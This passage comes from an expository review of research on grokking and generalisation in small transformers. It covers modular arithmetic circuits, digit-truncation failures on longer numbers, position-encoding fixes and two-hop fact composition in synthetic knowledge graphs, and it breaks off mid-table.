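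### Wrong labels and deleted neurons

Networks can also learn the rule when some training examples are wrong. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, gave a fraction of the training cells in modular arithmetic tables incorrect answers. Networks were able to memorise these answers and still get every held-out cell right. The researchers could identify the memorising neurons, and pruning them lowered accuracy on the corrupted cells and raised it on the others. With enough weight decay, the network first fitted everything and later dropped the corrupted answers, so training accuracy fell to the share of correct labels. This is expected from circuit efficiency, since each exception needs its own weights. The held-out cells still came from the same table, so the result shows robustness to bad training data, not to new kinds of input.

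How well the learned rule survives damage to the network depends on the learning rule, the procedure that works out each neuron's share of the error and turns it into weight changes. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, holding out 40% of the pairs. Under the standard procedure, the first layer's computation was concentrated in the equivalent of 154 neurons, and about 84 were nearly unused. Rescaling the error signals to the same size for every neuron in that layer spread the computation over the equivalent of 254 neurons. Both versions computed sums with the same trigonometric functions.

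| | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons deleted, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons that can go, weakest first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction (1,410 from scratch) | 640 | 1,540 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication (1,200 from scratch) | 1,800 | 1,940 |

The spread-out network tolerates deleted neurons better, but the concentrated one can be pruned further. The concentrated network also switches to subtraction more than twice as fast, largely because it has unused neurons available for the new task. Learning addition first slowed both networks on multiplication. Subtraction uses the same angles as addition and multiplication does not, which suggests that the networks carry over the angles rather than a broader grasp of arithmetic. Sager and colleagues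 also found that networks trained with some learning rules fitted the training data but did not grok within 15,000 epochs. Their paper uses "robustness" to mean tolerance of deleted neurons, and they did not test changed inputs.

### Random starts, rounding errors and size

Whether a network learns the rule at all can depend on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a published language model with only 11,856 weights on modular sums with single-digit numbers. He counted a run as grokked if its best held-out accuracy reached 70%, and reported success rates over many seeds.

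The success rate depended heavily on the settings. For addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 pairs in training, it was 20% without weight decay, 27% with a decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and 0% with 1.0. For (a × b + c × d) modulo 10, none of ten runs succeeded with about 8% of the possible inputs in training, and all five succeeded with 40%. A failed run may therefore reflect the amount of data more than what the network can learn.

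Running the same training on four processor threads instead of one changes only the rounding errors, because the computer adds numbers in a different order. This switched the outcome of 49 out of 300 seeds, and one seed went from 80% accuracy to zero. The total number of successes barely changed, with 74 on one thread and 81 on four. Moving from a CPU to a GPU switched 19 of 100 seeds, also with almost the same number of successes (86 and 85).

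Those numbers warrant some caution. With 80 pairs in training, at most 20 remain for the test, so a single answer can change the category of a run near the threshold. The delay was also short, with training accuracy ahead of held-out accuracy by a few tenths at most during the transition, and Ootani does not claim that the fragility persists in larger models. Even so, his experiments show that single runs can mislead. Three tidy conclusions from his own single runs, including that graphics processors suppress grokking, disappeared when he compared many seeds. He also found no circle in this network's embeddings, although the successful runs did produce more regular, wave-like scores.

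Networks can also learn the rule without a delay. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division. They measured how long each took to reach 99% held-out accuracy, and how long a network of the same size took to memorise an equally large set of random answers. Small networks generalised with no delay, even when they had room to memorise the whole training set, because generalising was faster than memorising. In larger networks, memorising sped up more than generalising did, and a delay appeared in all ten seeds at roughly the size where the two times became equal.

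Over ten primes between 97 and 139, the order of the crossing points almost perfectly matched the order of the observed sizes (correlation 0.99), but the delay began at networks about a third smaller than predicted. Song and Ye extrapolated their curves and predicted that no network size would show a consistent delay for primes above about 168. Consistent delays did disappear, but at a larger prime than predicted. They still occurred at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199.

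A smaller network or more training data can remove the delay in grokking, so grokking concerns when a network learns a rule. Learning a rule late does not in itself make it sounder than one learned immediately.

### Beyond the table

Reading the weights settles whether the learned formula follows the remainder rule or the subtract-once rule, which the held-out cells left open. The clock's formula is periodic, so in the modulo-5 example it agrees with the remainder rule. If someone placed 9 and 8 at their proper angles, the sum would land on 2, whereas the subtract-once rule gives 12. Mathematically, the formula holds for all whole numbers.

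The network as a whole does not extend to new numbers, because it cannot calculate an angle from a number. It computes the rotations, but it looks up each number's position on the circles in an embedding, which has one learned entry for each of the 113 symbols. Training put the symbol for 50 in the right place on each circle because 50 occurred in training equations. A new symbol for 113 should have the same position as 0, but its entry would start out arbitrary, and the network could not derive the right one from the other entries. Power and colleagues' networks have the same limit, as do networks that use the pizza algorithm.

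Nanda and colleagues' network cannot handle a new modulus, for a different reason. Its frequencies are multiples of 2π/113, and it chooses among 113 answers. The input doesn't include the modulus, so there is no way to specify another one. Similarly, a network trained only on addition modulo 7 would still answer 1 to 4 + 4 if the intended modulus were 5, where the right answer is 3. Handling a new modulus would require more training or a network built to infer the modulus from examples. Nanda and colleagues' network also cannot add three numbers, because its input has room for only two numbers and an equals sign.

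Writing numbers as digits would remove the fixed list of symbols. But the network would then have to compute the angle of 113 from the digits 1, 1 and 3, and neither the clock algorithm nor the pizza algorithm contains a step that does this.

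## The same sums written as text: moved positions, new wording and longer numbers

If a network reads sums as text, digit by digit, experimenters can test it on sums that are moved later in the text, reworded or made of longer numbers. Power and colleagues' networks could not take such inputs. A network that reads text also has to work out from the characters which digits belong to the same number and each digit's place value.

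### Moving the sum along the line

Nikolay Yudin, an independent researcher, tested moved positions and new wording in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, a preprint from January 2026. The task was again addition modulo 97, now written as a line of text of up to 100 characters. The transformer had the same depth, width and number of attention heads as Power and colleagues' network. It was trained on half of the 9,409 ordered pairs, and the baseline version was trained on sums in a single simple format.

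The baseline scored 96.8% on 400 held-out pairs in that format, which would normally count as having learned modular addition. Accuracy fell to 14.9% when Yudin put filler text before the sums, which shifted their position in the line. It fell to 1.2% on questions and commands with new phrasings, close to the roughly 1% expected from guessing.

Even the 14.9% makes the accuracy look better than it is, because it is an average over seven starting positions. The table gives the percentage accuracy at each position for the baseline and for three networks trained differently.

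| Sum starts at character | Baseline | Varied positions | Varied positions and wording | Varied positions and wording, no absolute positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 33.7 |
| 24 | 1.3 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 33.3 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 39.7 |
| 48 | 1.0 | 98.3 | 97.3 | 35.0 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 97.7 | 99.3 | 36.0 |

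The baseline adds correctly at position 0 and guesses everywhere else. Yudin drew the test pairs at random, apparently without excluding the training pairs. If so, the network failed even on sums it had been trained on when they were moved by eight characters.

The likely cause is that the network tracks order with absolute positions. Each of the 100 places in the line has its own learned list of numbers, which the network adds to the embedding of the character there. In the baseline's training data the digits always stood near the start of the line, so training did not shape the lists for later places to mark, say, the tens digit of the first number. Yudin did not examine the network's internals to confirm this.

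For the second column, Yudin varied where the sums started in the text during training, at first between characters 10 and 30, then between 10 and 50, and finally between 10 and 70. Each pair appeared in four versions, with a penalty if the network's scores for the four disagreed. Accuracy rose to 97% or more from position 16 onwards, but at position 0, where the baseline had been nearly perfect, it was 5.7%. Yudin had deliberately left the first ten positions out of training as a stress test, and the network failed it because it had not learned to ignore position.

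Accuracy dropped on new phrasings partly because that test also moved the sums to random places. Varying only the positions in training raised accuracy on new phrasings from 1.2% to 60.3%. Training with varied wording as well, and with special markers around the sums, raised it to 80.5%. Putting the markers around the test sums too raised it to 94.5%. Some of the failure therefore comes from the wording itself, or from difficulty finding the sum among the words.

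The last column shows the results for a network without absolute positions. Yudin replaced them with a scheme modelled on ALiBi, in which attention between two characters weakens with distance, so that only relative position matters. This network never learned the task properly and scored 21.4% on the ordinary test, but its accuracy was about the same wherever the sum appeared in the line.

This single-author preprint used three random starts per setting and stopped every run after 5,000 steps. It does not show a long delay before generalization, so it tests the end state of grokking without the plateau. Nobody has checked whether the baseline would have succeeded with another 100,000 steps, but this seems unlikely because no training sum appeared at position 8.

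### The digits the network ignores

Models fail in a more orderly way on numbers longer than any in training. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained small GPT-style transformers on 10,000 sums of three-digit numbers and on 50,000 products. They padded every number on the left with zeros to a fixed length, so that each digit place always had the same position. The networks reached almost 100% accuracy on unseen three-digit problems and 0% on longer ones.

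The network's wrong answers were what you get by using only the last three digits of each number. For 1,349 + 2,705 it gave 1,054, which is 349 + 705. For 3,128 × 4,256 it gave 32,768, which is 128 × 256. The researchers checked every pair of numbers below 10,000, and the network's output matched this rule each time.

The thousands digit was 0 in every training example, so nothing in training made the output depend on it. Two variations support this explanation. Networks trained on numbers whose tens digit was always 0 later ignored the tens digit, and those trained on numbers whose units digit was always 0 ignored the units digit. The truncation also appeared in networks of three sizes and with larger training sets.

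For example, a network trained on three-digit numbers and given 1234 + 5678 drops the 1 and the 5 and computes 234 + 678 = 912, while the true sum is 6912. This is wrong for ordinary addition but right for addition modulo 100, because 912 and 6912 both give 12. It is wrong modulo 101, where 912 gives 3 and 6912 gives 44. The dropped digits are worth 6,000, which is a multiple of 100 but leaves a remainder of 41 when divided by 101.

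Jelassi and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers can extend addition to longer numbers modulo 100 but not modulo 101. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explained why in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* and tested their explanation on eight moduli. They trained six-layer transformers with absolute positions on sums of four-digit numbers, then tested them on numbers of one to nine digits. Here are the accuracies for five of the moduli, in per cent.

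| Modulus | 4 digits, as in training | 5 digits | 6 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits | Predicted for long numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 99.3 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 100 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 100 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 33.7 | 33.3 |
| 201 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A network trained on n digits drops k × 10ⁿ from the sum, where k is the sum of the two leading parts it ignores (1 + 5 = 6 in the example). Its answer is right exactly when p divides k × 10ⁿ. This happens exactly when p′ divides k, where p′ is p divided by the greatest common divisor of p and 10ⁿ. For long random numbers, the predicted accuracy is therefore about 1/p′.

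For modulus 100, p′ is 1 and every answer is right. For modulus 150, p′ is 3 and a third of the answers are right. For modulus 101, p′ is 101, which explains the zero in the five-digit column. With one extra digit on each number, k is at most 9 + 9 = 18, so it cannot be a multiple of 101. For modulus 201, two extra digits are also too few because k is at most 198, and the first correct answers appear at seven digits.

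The network that gets every nine-digit sum right modulo 100 and the one that gets 1% of them right modulo 101 follow the same procedure. Both ignore the higher digits, because those places were empty in training. Their scores differ because the higher digits don't affect the answer modulo 100 but do modulo 101. A correct answer on a longer input is therefore weak evidence of a general rule unless ignoring the higher digits would have given a different answer. For example, after three-digit training, a network adding modulo 150 gets 1234 + 5678 right (12), but it also answers 12 for 1234 + 4678, where the correct answer is 62.

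For moduli 50 and 200, the theory predicts 100% accuracy on long numbers, but the accuracy Xu and colleagues report drops to between 91% and 95%, even though they describe the generalisation as flawless. For modulus 201, between 90% and 97% of the outputs on longer numbers matched the truncated sum. The digits that the theory says are ignored must therefore have occasionally affected the computation. The theorems assume unlimited training, which may account for the gap.

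The network was at least 98.5% accurate on shorter numbers, of one to three digits, for every modulus. This too depends on the training data. The researchers note that if the four-digit training numbers had all begun with a digit above 5, the network would fail on shorter ones, because it would have had no training on zeros in the leading place.

### Short programs and long inputs

Dropping the extra digits is one of many functions that fit the training sums. To predict when a network will learn one that works at every length, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L solves the task at all lengths. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a small programming language whose instructions mirror what the layers of a transformer can do, such as picking out earlier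 positions that match a condition and combining their contents. The restricted version leaves out operations that are hard for transformers to learn, such as free arithmetic on positions.

The idea behind it is that training favours simple functions. A network trained on short examples will therefore generalise to longer ones if the simplest program that handles the short examples also handles long ones. If a trick that works only on short inputs is simpler, the network will probably learn that instead.

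To copy a string in which no symbol occurs twice, such as k d q, a network can find the symbol it has just written in the original string and write the one that follows. This works for strings of any length. In k d k q, two different symbols follow k, so the network has to keep track of which k it has reached. *Born a Transformer* (2025) explains that, according to the theory, copying should extend to longer inputs more readily when all symbols are different, while copying forwards and backwards should be equally hard. A transformer can in principle express all of these tasks, so the predictions concern what it learns in training.

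Addition in the usual notation is hard to extend to longer numbers. To write each digit of the answer, the network has to find the two digits with the same place value, and how far back they are depends on the length of the numbers. It also has to write the leading digit first, even though that digit may depend on a carry from the far end. Writing the answer backwards, units first, makes each carry available when it is needed. Index hints, which are extra symbols placed before the digits to mark their places, let the network find matching digits by looking for the same symbol. Zhou and colleagues found that addition extended much better to longer numbers with both changes.

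The conjecture describes only a tendency, and it depends on having picked the right language for measuring how short a program is. Huang and colleagues have since given a formal theory of length generalisation in the same spirit. Still, the conjecture makes testable predictions, and it explains why networks can fail at a task that seems trivial to people, such as counting, at the first unfamiliar length. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), networks were trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested on sequences of up to 400. Their error rate rose sharply as soon as the sequences were longer than 50 symbols.

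The same experiments also tested other ways of turning symbols into numbers, such as continuous embeddings, in which an entry varies smoothly with the value. These worked better on new symbols. Nanda and colleagues' network had this problem with new symbols too, and could not handle 113 because it had no learned entry for it.

Part of the difficulty comes from the architecture. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory in the same way after each, so a longer input only adds more of the same steps. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* compares transformers with recurrent networks on state tracking, where the network has to follow a value through a series of changes. As sequences got longer, the amount of data transformers needed grew much faster than it did for recurrent networks, even when the test inputs were no longer than the training ones.

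### Telling the network which digits belong together

Most fixes for failures on addition change how the network marks positions. Relative positions record only how far apart two characters are. Xu and colleagues report that Jelassi and colleagues' networks, using relative positions, learned to add 5-digit numbers and could then add 20-digit ones. McLeish and colleagues used abacus embeddings, which label each digit by its place within its own number. With these, a 16-layer transformer trained on numbers of up to 20 digits generalised to 100-digit numbers.

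*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gave the same position label to all digits of the same place value, so that the tens digits of both numbers and of the answer share one label. A one-layer transformer trained this way on sums of one to 30 digits could add numbers of up to 200 digits. The figures come from separate experiments with different networks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

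Relative positions should work for addition because adding repeats the same small step in every column. If the network handles each column by reference to its neighbours, it can treat an extra column on the left like any other. Xu and colleagues argue that a network with relative positions, trained on n-digit numbers, should then fail on longer ones only when a carry has to travel further than any carry in training. That requires n − 1 consecutive columns in which the two digits add up to 9, and they put the probability below 1 in 10ⁿ⁻¹.

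The argument does not extend to other operations. Modulo 101, a 1 in the hundreds place adds 100 to the remainder and a 1 in the thousands place adds 91. A column's contribution therefore depends on its position, so relative positions fail modulo 101 as absolute ones do. They also help little with multiplication, where each digit of the answer depends on a growing number of digit pairs.

Another approach is the scratchpad, where the network writes out intermediate steps before the answer. This can break a long computation into pieces that each need only a few earlier symbols. Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that scratchpads improve generalisation to longer arithmetic problems. In 2025 Cho and colleagues combined scratchpads designed for the task with several levels of position coupling. Their networks generalised to two to three times the training length on multiplication and on sums of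 many numbers, where the test problems had both longer numbers and more of them.

All of these methods supply information that the plain networks did not find, because whoever designs the labels already knows that digits of equal place value belong together. The results show that a small transformer can apply the addition rule to numbers longer than those in its training data, up to more than six times the training length with position coupling, but they are little evidence of what a network learns from the sums alone.

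### One failure behind another

Shintani examined the plain case in more detail. He trained a one-layer network of width 16 on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. These sums contain every single-digit step that longer addition needs, but the network got almost no three-digit sums right. Shintani then added training examples to correct one fault at a time and found that each correction exposed another fault.

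As described earlier, the network could no longer solve two-digit sums when they were written with leading zeros. Training on that layout as well raised accuracy on it to 44%, averaged over five random starts, but accuracy on the ordinary two-digit layout fell from 92% to 59%. With each of three schemes for marking positions, including a simplified position coupling, the network still got almost no sums fully correct. Position coupling raised the share of single characters it predicted correctly from 20% to 33%.

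This seems to conflict with Cho and colleagues' 200-digit result, but Shintani used simplified versions and a very small network. His training numbers also all had the same length, whereas theirs ranged from one digit to 30. Training on 30 different lengths encourages a network to rely on the labels, which training on a single length does not do.

When two-digit numbers are added, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, because it is a carry. The network treated the hundreds digit as a carry in longer sums too. In a sum such as 289 + 173 = 462, it favoured 1 over 4 in the hundreds place, because 89 + 73 carries. Xu, Zhao and colleagues had argued from theory that a network trained on n digits can only produce 0 or 1 in the next place to the left. Extra examples chosen to correct the hundreds digit reversed the preference, but the same number of the old kind did not.

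Even so, at most 4.5% of three-digit sums came out fully right. In sums with no carry into the hundreds, the network now got the first two digits of the answer right 69% of the time, but only 5% of those answers also had both of the last two digits right. It could do the upper part and, in two-digit sums, the lower part, but could not combine them. Examples that taught the lower digits alongside the correct upper ones raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the type of sum, compared with 31% to 42% for a control with the same amount of added data. In a larger network, with two layers of width 32, accuracy was 72% to 75%, and nearly all the remaining errors in sums with a correct upper part were in the tens digit. Another batch of examples, aimed at that digit, raised accuracy on the hardest type of sum from 66% to 82%.

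By then the network had been taught a good deal about three-digit sums, so the 82% reflects that teaching, not how well two-digit training carries over to longer numbers. Shintani's evidence for the carry explanation comes from the network's answers, scores and attention, without a full account of its weights, and the networks are far smaller than any in practical use. The experiment is useful because its control groups show that, at each stage, examples addressing the specific fault helped, while more data of the old kind did not have the same effect.

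### Test sets that are too kind

A high score on longer inputs can also come from the way the test inputs were generated. Kirk (2026), in *Statistical Bias Leads to Overestimated OOD Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on several artificial algorithmic tasks and varied the extent of statistical biases in the examples, meaning regularities that predict the answer without the rule. The networks relied heavily on these biases, so when the out-of-distribution test also contained them, the scores overstated how well the networks generalised.

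Suppose a network adding two numbers carries into a column whenever the two digits to the right add up to 10 or more, but ignores any carry into those digits. It computes 345 + 178 = 523 correctly. For 357 + 148 it gives 405 instead of 505, because 5 + 4 is only 9 and it ignores the carry from 7 + 8. With randomly chosen digits, this shortcut gets about 91% of three-digit sums right and about 65% of ten-digit sums. The same network would score zero on a test made up of sums in which a carry passes through a long run of columns whose digits add up to 9. A researcher who saw only the scores on random digits might well conclude that the network had learned to add and just made more mistakes on long numbers.

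Random digits rarely produce such runs, so the experimenter has to include them deliberately. The experimenter must also deliberately test moduli such as 101, which reveal when a model ignores digits, and sums that start at position 0 when the training sums started at position 10. Designing any of these tests requires some idea of the shortcut beforehand.

Another approach is to check which symbols the network uses. *Attend or Perish*, a 2025 benchmark by Spiegel and colleagues, has five algorithmic tasks with no upper limit on the inputs. For each task, the researchers know which earlier symbols a correct method must consult at every step, so they can compare these with the network's attention while testing it on longer inputs and new ranges of values. By intervening on the attention, they found that it was a direct cause of the failures on unfamiliar inputs.

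## Stored facts: chaining two of them and comparing two of them

In two-hop composition, such as naming the birthplace of Anna's mother, a network has to recall two facts from its weights, whereas an addition problem contains everything needed to solve it. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks learn two-hop composition through delayed generalisation, and whether the skill extends to facts that a network has stored but never combined with others.

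### A world of 40,000 invented facts

The researchers generated a random knowledge graph, a set of entities connected by labelled relations, with 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity had 20 of these relations, and each relation led to a random entity, so the graph contained 40,000 single facts of the form "Anna, mother, Maria". Two facts that share an entity form a chain. If Anna's mother is Maria and Maria's birthplace is Turin, the network should complete "Anna, mother, birthplace" with "Turin", without first writing down Maria, the bridge entity.

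The training set contained all 40,000 single facts, but its chains used only a random 95% of them, which I will call the chained facts. The other 2,000, the isolated facts, appeared only on their own. The in-distribution test used new chains made from chained facts, and the OOD test used chains in which both facts were isolated. The rule is the same in both tests and the network has stored all the facts involved, so a network that had learned the rule in general would pass both.

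The network was a standard transformer with eight layers, trained with weight decay. In the main run, with 273,600 chains in the training set, training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps. In-distribution accuracy had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but it became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. OOD accuracy was still zero when the researchers stopped training at 2 million steps. Larger networks needed fewer steps but had the same outcome. Splitting each entity's name into two symbols, like a first name and a surname, delayed in-distribution generalisation and left OOD accuracy at zero.

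In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network and found which half of the chain causes the problem by also testing chains that mix the two kinds of fact.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on unseen chains |
|---|---|---|
| Chained | Chained | Perfect, after a delay |
| Isolated | Chained | Rises later still, and only partly |
| Chained | Isolated | Near chance throughout |
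| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance throughout |

A network can therefore start a chain from a fact it has only met singly, but it cannot finish one with such a fact.

### Following a fact through the layers

Wang and colleagues used two techniques to find out why. A transformer keeps a list of numbers at each position of its input, and every layer revises these lists. After the last layer, a conversion turns the list at the last position into a score for every possible answer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a list from a middle layer. If Maria gets the top score at the position of "mother" after layer 5, the network has probably retrieved the name of Anna's mother by then.

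The logit lens cannot establish that the later layers use this information. For that, the researchers used causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. The network answers "Anna, mother, birthplace", and the researchers record all its lists.
2. They change one input symbol, for instance "mother" to "teacher", so that the answer changes, and record the lists again.
3. They repeat the first run but overwrite one list with its counterpart from the second run. If the answer changes, it depends on that list.

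The larger the share of examples in which the answer changes, the stronger the dependence. Wang and colleagues applied both techniques to 300 training chains at many points during training. In the network that had generalised, the lower layers, up to layer 5, look up the first fact and store Maria at the position of "mother" and the relation "birthplace" at the last position. The upper layers use both to look up Maria's birthplace.

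The network already represented Maria at layer 5 when it had just fitted its training data. But overwriting that representation then hardly affected the answer, which suggests that the network was still recalling most training chains as separate entries. The answer came to depend on the representation much more during the long plateau, as the upper layers took over the second lookup.

This arrangement explains the OOD failure. In a standard transformer each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot use a fact that only the lower layers have stored. The network needs a second copy of Maria's birthplace in the upper layers, and training produces one only if some chains use that fact as their second step. The lower layers alone can answer the single question "Maria, birthplace", so the upper layers never acquire a copy of isolated facts. The logit lens confirmed that the first half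 of the circuit still works in the OOD test. Maria and "birthplace" appear in the expected positions at layer 5, but the upper layers have no matching entry.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* inferred this explanation from an already trained network. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) tested it by changing the training set. When some chained facts never appeared as the second step of any training chain, the network failed on new chains that needed those facts second. Facts that appeared more often as a second step also became usable sooner.

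Zhang and colleagues refined the explanation by examining what the upper layers learn from single facts. When a question involves one fact, the answer is already present by layer 5, and a linear map (multiplication by one fixed matrix) reproduces nearly everything the later layers do to it. A linear map fits much worse for a chain. Training on single facts therefore teaches the upper layers to pass an answer on, but chains require them to look one up. The researchers then retrained only the layers from 5 upwards on isolated facts, feeding them the internal lists for an entity and a relation in place of the symbols. Accuracy on the failing chains improved substantially, although the retraining included no chains.

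### Why comparing two facts works

Comparing two people's ages also requires two stored facts, but on this task the same kind of network generalised OOD. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 entities one of 20 values for each of 20 attributes, such as age. The training set included all 20,000 single facts, but its comparisons used only 90% of them. Accuracy on unseen comparisons between those facts rose late, as it had for chains, but this time it also rose for comparisons between the other 10%.

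Chaining and comparing differ in the order of the lookups. To find the birthplace of Anna's mother, the network must identify the mother before it can look up her birthplace. To compare Anna's age with Ben's, it can look up both ages at once. Causal tracing and the logit lens showed that the lower layers do retrieve the two ages in parallel, and the upper layers then compare them and choose among "younger", "contemporary" and "older". Comparison therefore needs only one copy of each fact, in the lower layers. The network stores isolated facts there too, because it needs them to answer questions about a single fact.

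The comparison test is also milder than its name suggests. The upper layers apply a rule to pairs of values, and there are only 400 pairs. At the ratio used in the main run, training included about 130,000 comparisons, so the network had seen every pair many times. Only the lookup had to work on facts that were absent from the training comparisons. A test with a 21st value would be closer to giving Nanda and colleagues' network a number for which it had no learned entry.

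In a harder version, the researchers left some people's ages, such as Anna's, out of the training data. For each of these people, the data included only a few comparisons with people whose ages were given. The network then had to compare two people whose ages were missing, and got 99.3% right. Inspection showed that it had worked out most of the missing ages and stored them like ordinary facts. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models of the time, scored at most 37.3% with the facts in their prompts, where guessing gives 33.3%. The comparison was uneven, because the small network had trained on those facts and on that task, while the language models only had the facts in their prompts.

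### The ratio of chains to single facts

How soon a network generalises in distribution depends on the ratio of inferred facts (here, chains) in the training set to the single facts they come from. In the main run of the chain experiment this ratio was 7.2. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% in-distribution accuracy before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was almost no delay.

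Wang and colleagues explain this by circuit efficiency, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition. They roughly estimate the weights each circuit needs by counting the items it has to store. A memorising circuit stores all the single facts and all the training chains. The two-step circuit stores the single facts in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of those that occur as a second step. The counts for the graph with 2,000 entities are as follows.

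| Ratio | Chains in training | Share of all possible chains between chained facts | Items to memorise | Items in the two-step circuit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 19% | 176,800 | 78,000 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 313,600 | 78,000 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 95% | 724,000 | 78,000 |

The two-step circuit needs almost nothing extra to handle more chains, so the model switches to it earlier in training when the ratio of chains to stored facts is higher. Stronger weight decay should also make the switch happen earlier, and it did in the experiments.

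Adding chains also enlarges the training set, so the researchers ran a second experiment to separate the effects of ratio and size. They kept the ratio at 9 and varied the number of entities, which scales single facts and chains together. The gap between fitting the training set and generalising, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same. They conclude that the make-up of the data matters and its size does not, which they present as a correction to earlier work on grokking that had proposed a critical data size.

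The correction is smaller than it sounds, because Varma and colleagues' experiments could not separate the size of the training set from the share of the table it covers. On a table of fixed size, such as addition modulo 113, the two increase together. The graph experiments have a similar ambiguity. Every entity has 20 relations, so a chained fact can begin about 19 chains with another chained fact. The ratio is therefore about 19 times the share of possible chains in the training set, and the experiments cannot vary one without the other. The results fit the simpler statement that a network generalises sooner when it has seen a larger share of the possible combinations, as Power and colleagues found for operation tables.

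OOD accuracy on isolated facts was zero at every ratio and every size, because the added chains never used an isolated fact in the second step.

### One set of layers used twice

If the trouble is that the upper layers lack the facts stored in the lower ones, sharing weights between them should help. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, and OOD accuracy rose, though much later than in-distribution accuracy.

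Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. They trained a four-layer block on a graph of the same size, applying it one, two, four or eight times to each input. With one pass, equivalent to an ordinary four-layer transformer, OOD accuracy stayed at zero. The network learned to chain isolated facts after about 7,000 epochs with two passes and about 2,000 with four. The late improvement came in two stages, first on combinations of chained facts and then on combinations of isolated ones. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes through the block, never got past the first stage.

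Sharing layers may not be enough. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a two-pass network fitted all its training data after 3,000 epochs and found the bridge entity before the second pass, yet its accuracy on new chains was far from perfect, especially OOD. The second pass uses the same weights that had learned all the individual facts, so missing storage cannot fully explain the errors. Part of the shortfall might come from too little training, since Kohli and colleagues' two-pass network needed 7,000 epochs. The other possible cause is that a question about a single fact presents Maria as an input symbol, whereas a chain presents her as a result the network has just computed, and a lookup that works for one form may not work for the other.

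### Late accuracy without the circuit

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what a network with shared layers gains from training long after it has fit the training data. The experiments used a graph of the same size and a ratio of 18. Training accuracy saturated after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, the correct bridge entity in chains of isolated facts became increasingly detectable with the logit lens. Correct answers to these chains came later, and accuracy stabilised only after about a million steps. This doesn't contradict the zero accuracy after 2 million steps in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, which used a different architecture.

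The researchers then shortened the training by adding chains that pair each isolated fact needed for the test with a chained one, using the isolated fact as the first step in some chains and the second in others. The test chains, in which both facts were isolated, stayed out of the training set. The network learned to answer them within 300,000 steps, and whenever it was right, the logit lens showed the correct bridge entity in its middle layers. It did as well on new facts as the network trained for a million steps. He and colleagues conclude that grokked and non-grokked networks follow the same path, and that long training gradually connects memorised facts to a path that already exists for other facts.

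That conclusion holds for the circuit, but the two networks did not solve the same problem. In the faster run, the formerly isolated facts had already appeared in chains during training, so the test measured new combinations of chained facts. The slower network had to chain facts it had seen only individually. The comparison shows that more varied chains can replace a long training run, which is useful when such chains are available.

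The researchers trained a third network with added chains that used the isolated facts only in the second step. Its accuracy on the test rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but the logit lens did not find the bridge entity in its middle layers. The researchers call this "fake grokking". The lens result alone is weak evidence, because the lens would miss a bridge entity that the network encodes in some unusual form. A further experiment supports it. The researchers continued training each network on 2,000 new single facts, mixed with 8,000 old ones and the chains they form. The third network memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

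The networks that did have the circuit answered correctly almost at once when a chain had a new fact first and an old one second. When the new fact came second, they found the right bridge entity but still failed. Even with shared layers, networks could not use a fact learned as a single question as a second step until they had trained much longer or seen more chains containing it. He and colleagues tried only a few ways of adding chains because runs often exceed a million steps, so it is unclear how common fake grokking is.

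### Changing the training data instead

Several groups have left the architecture alone and changed what the network reads.

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, started with a set of real questions based on Wikipedia that had only about one inferred fact for every two single ones. They raised the ratio of inferred to single facts by generating more of both with a language model. The comparison data grew from 120 single and 60 inferred facts to 1,000 and 8,000, and the chaining data grew from 200 and 100 to 800 and 5,000. A small GPT-2-style network trained from scratch on the enlarged data reached these accuracies.

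| | Comparison, in-distribution | Comparison, OOD | Chains, in-distribution | Chains, OOD |
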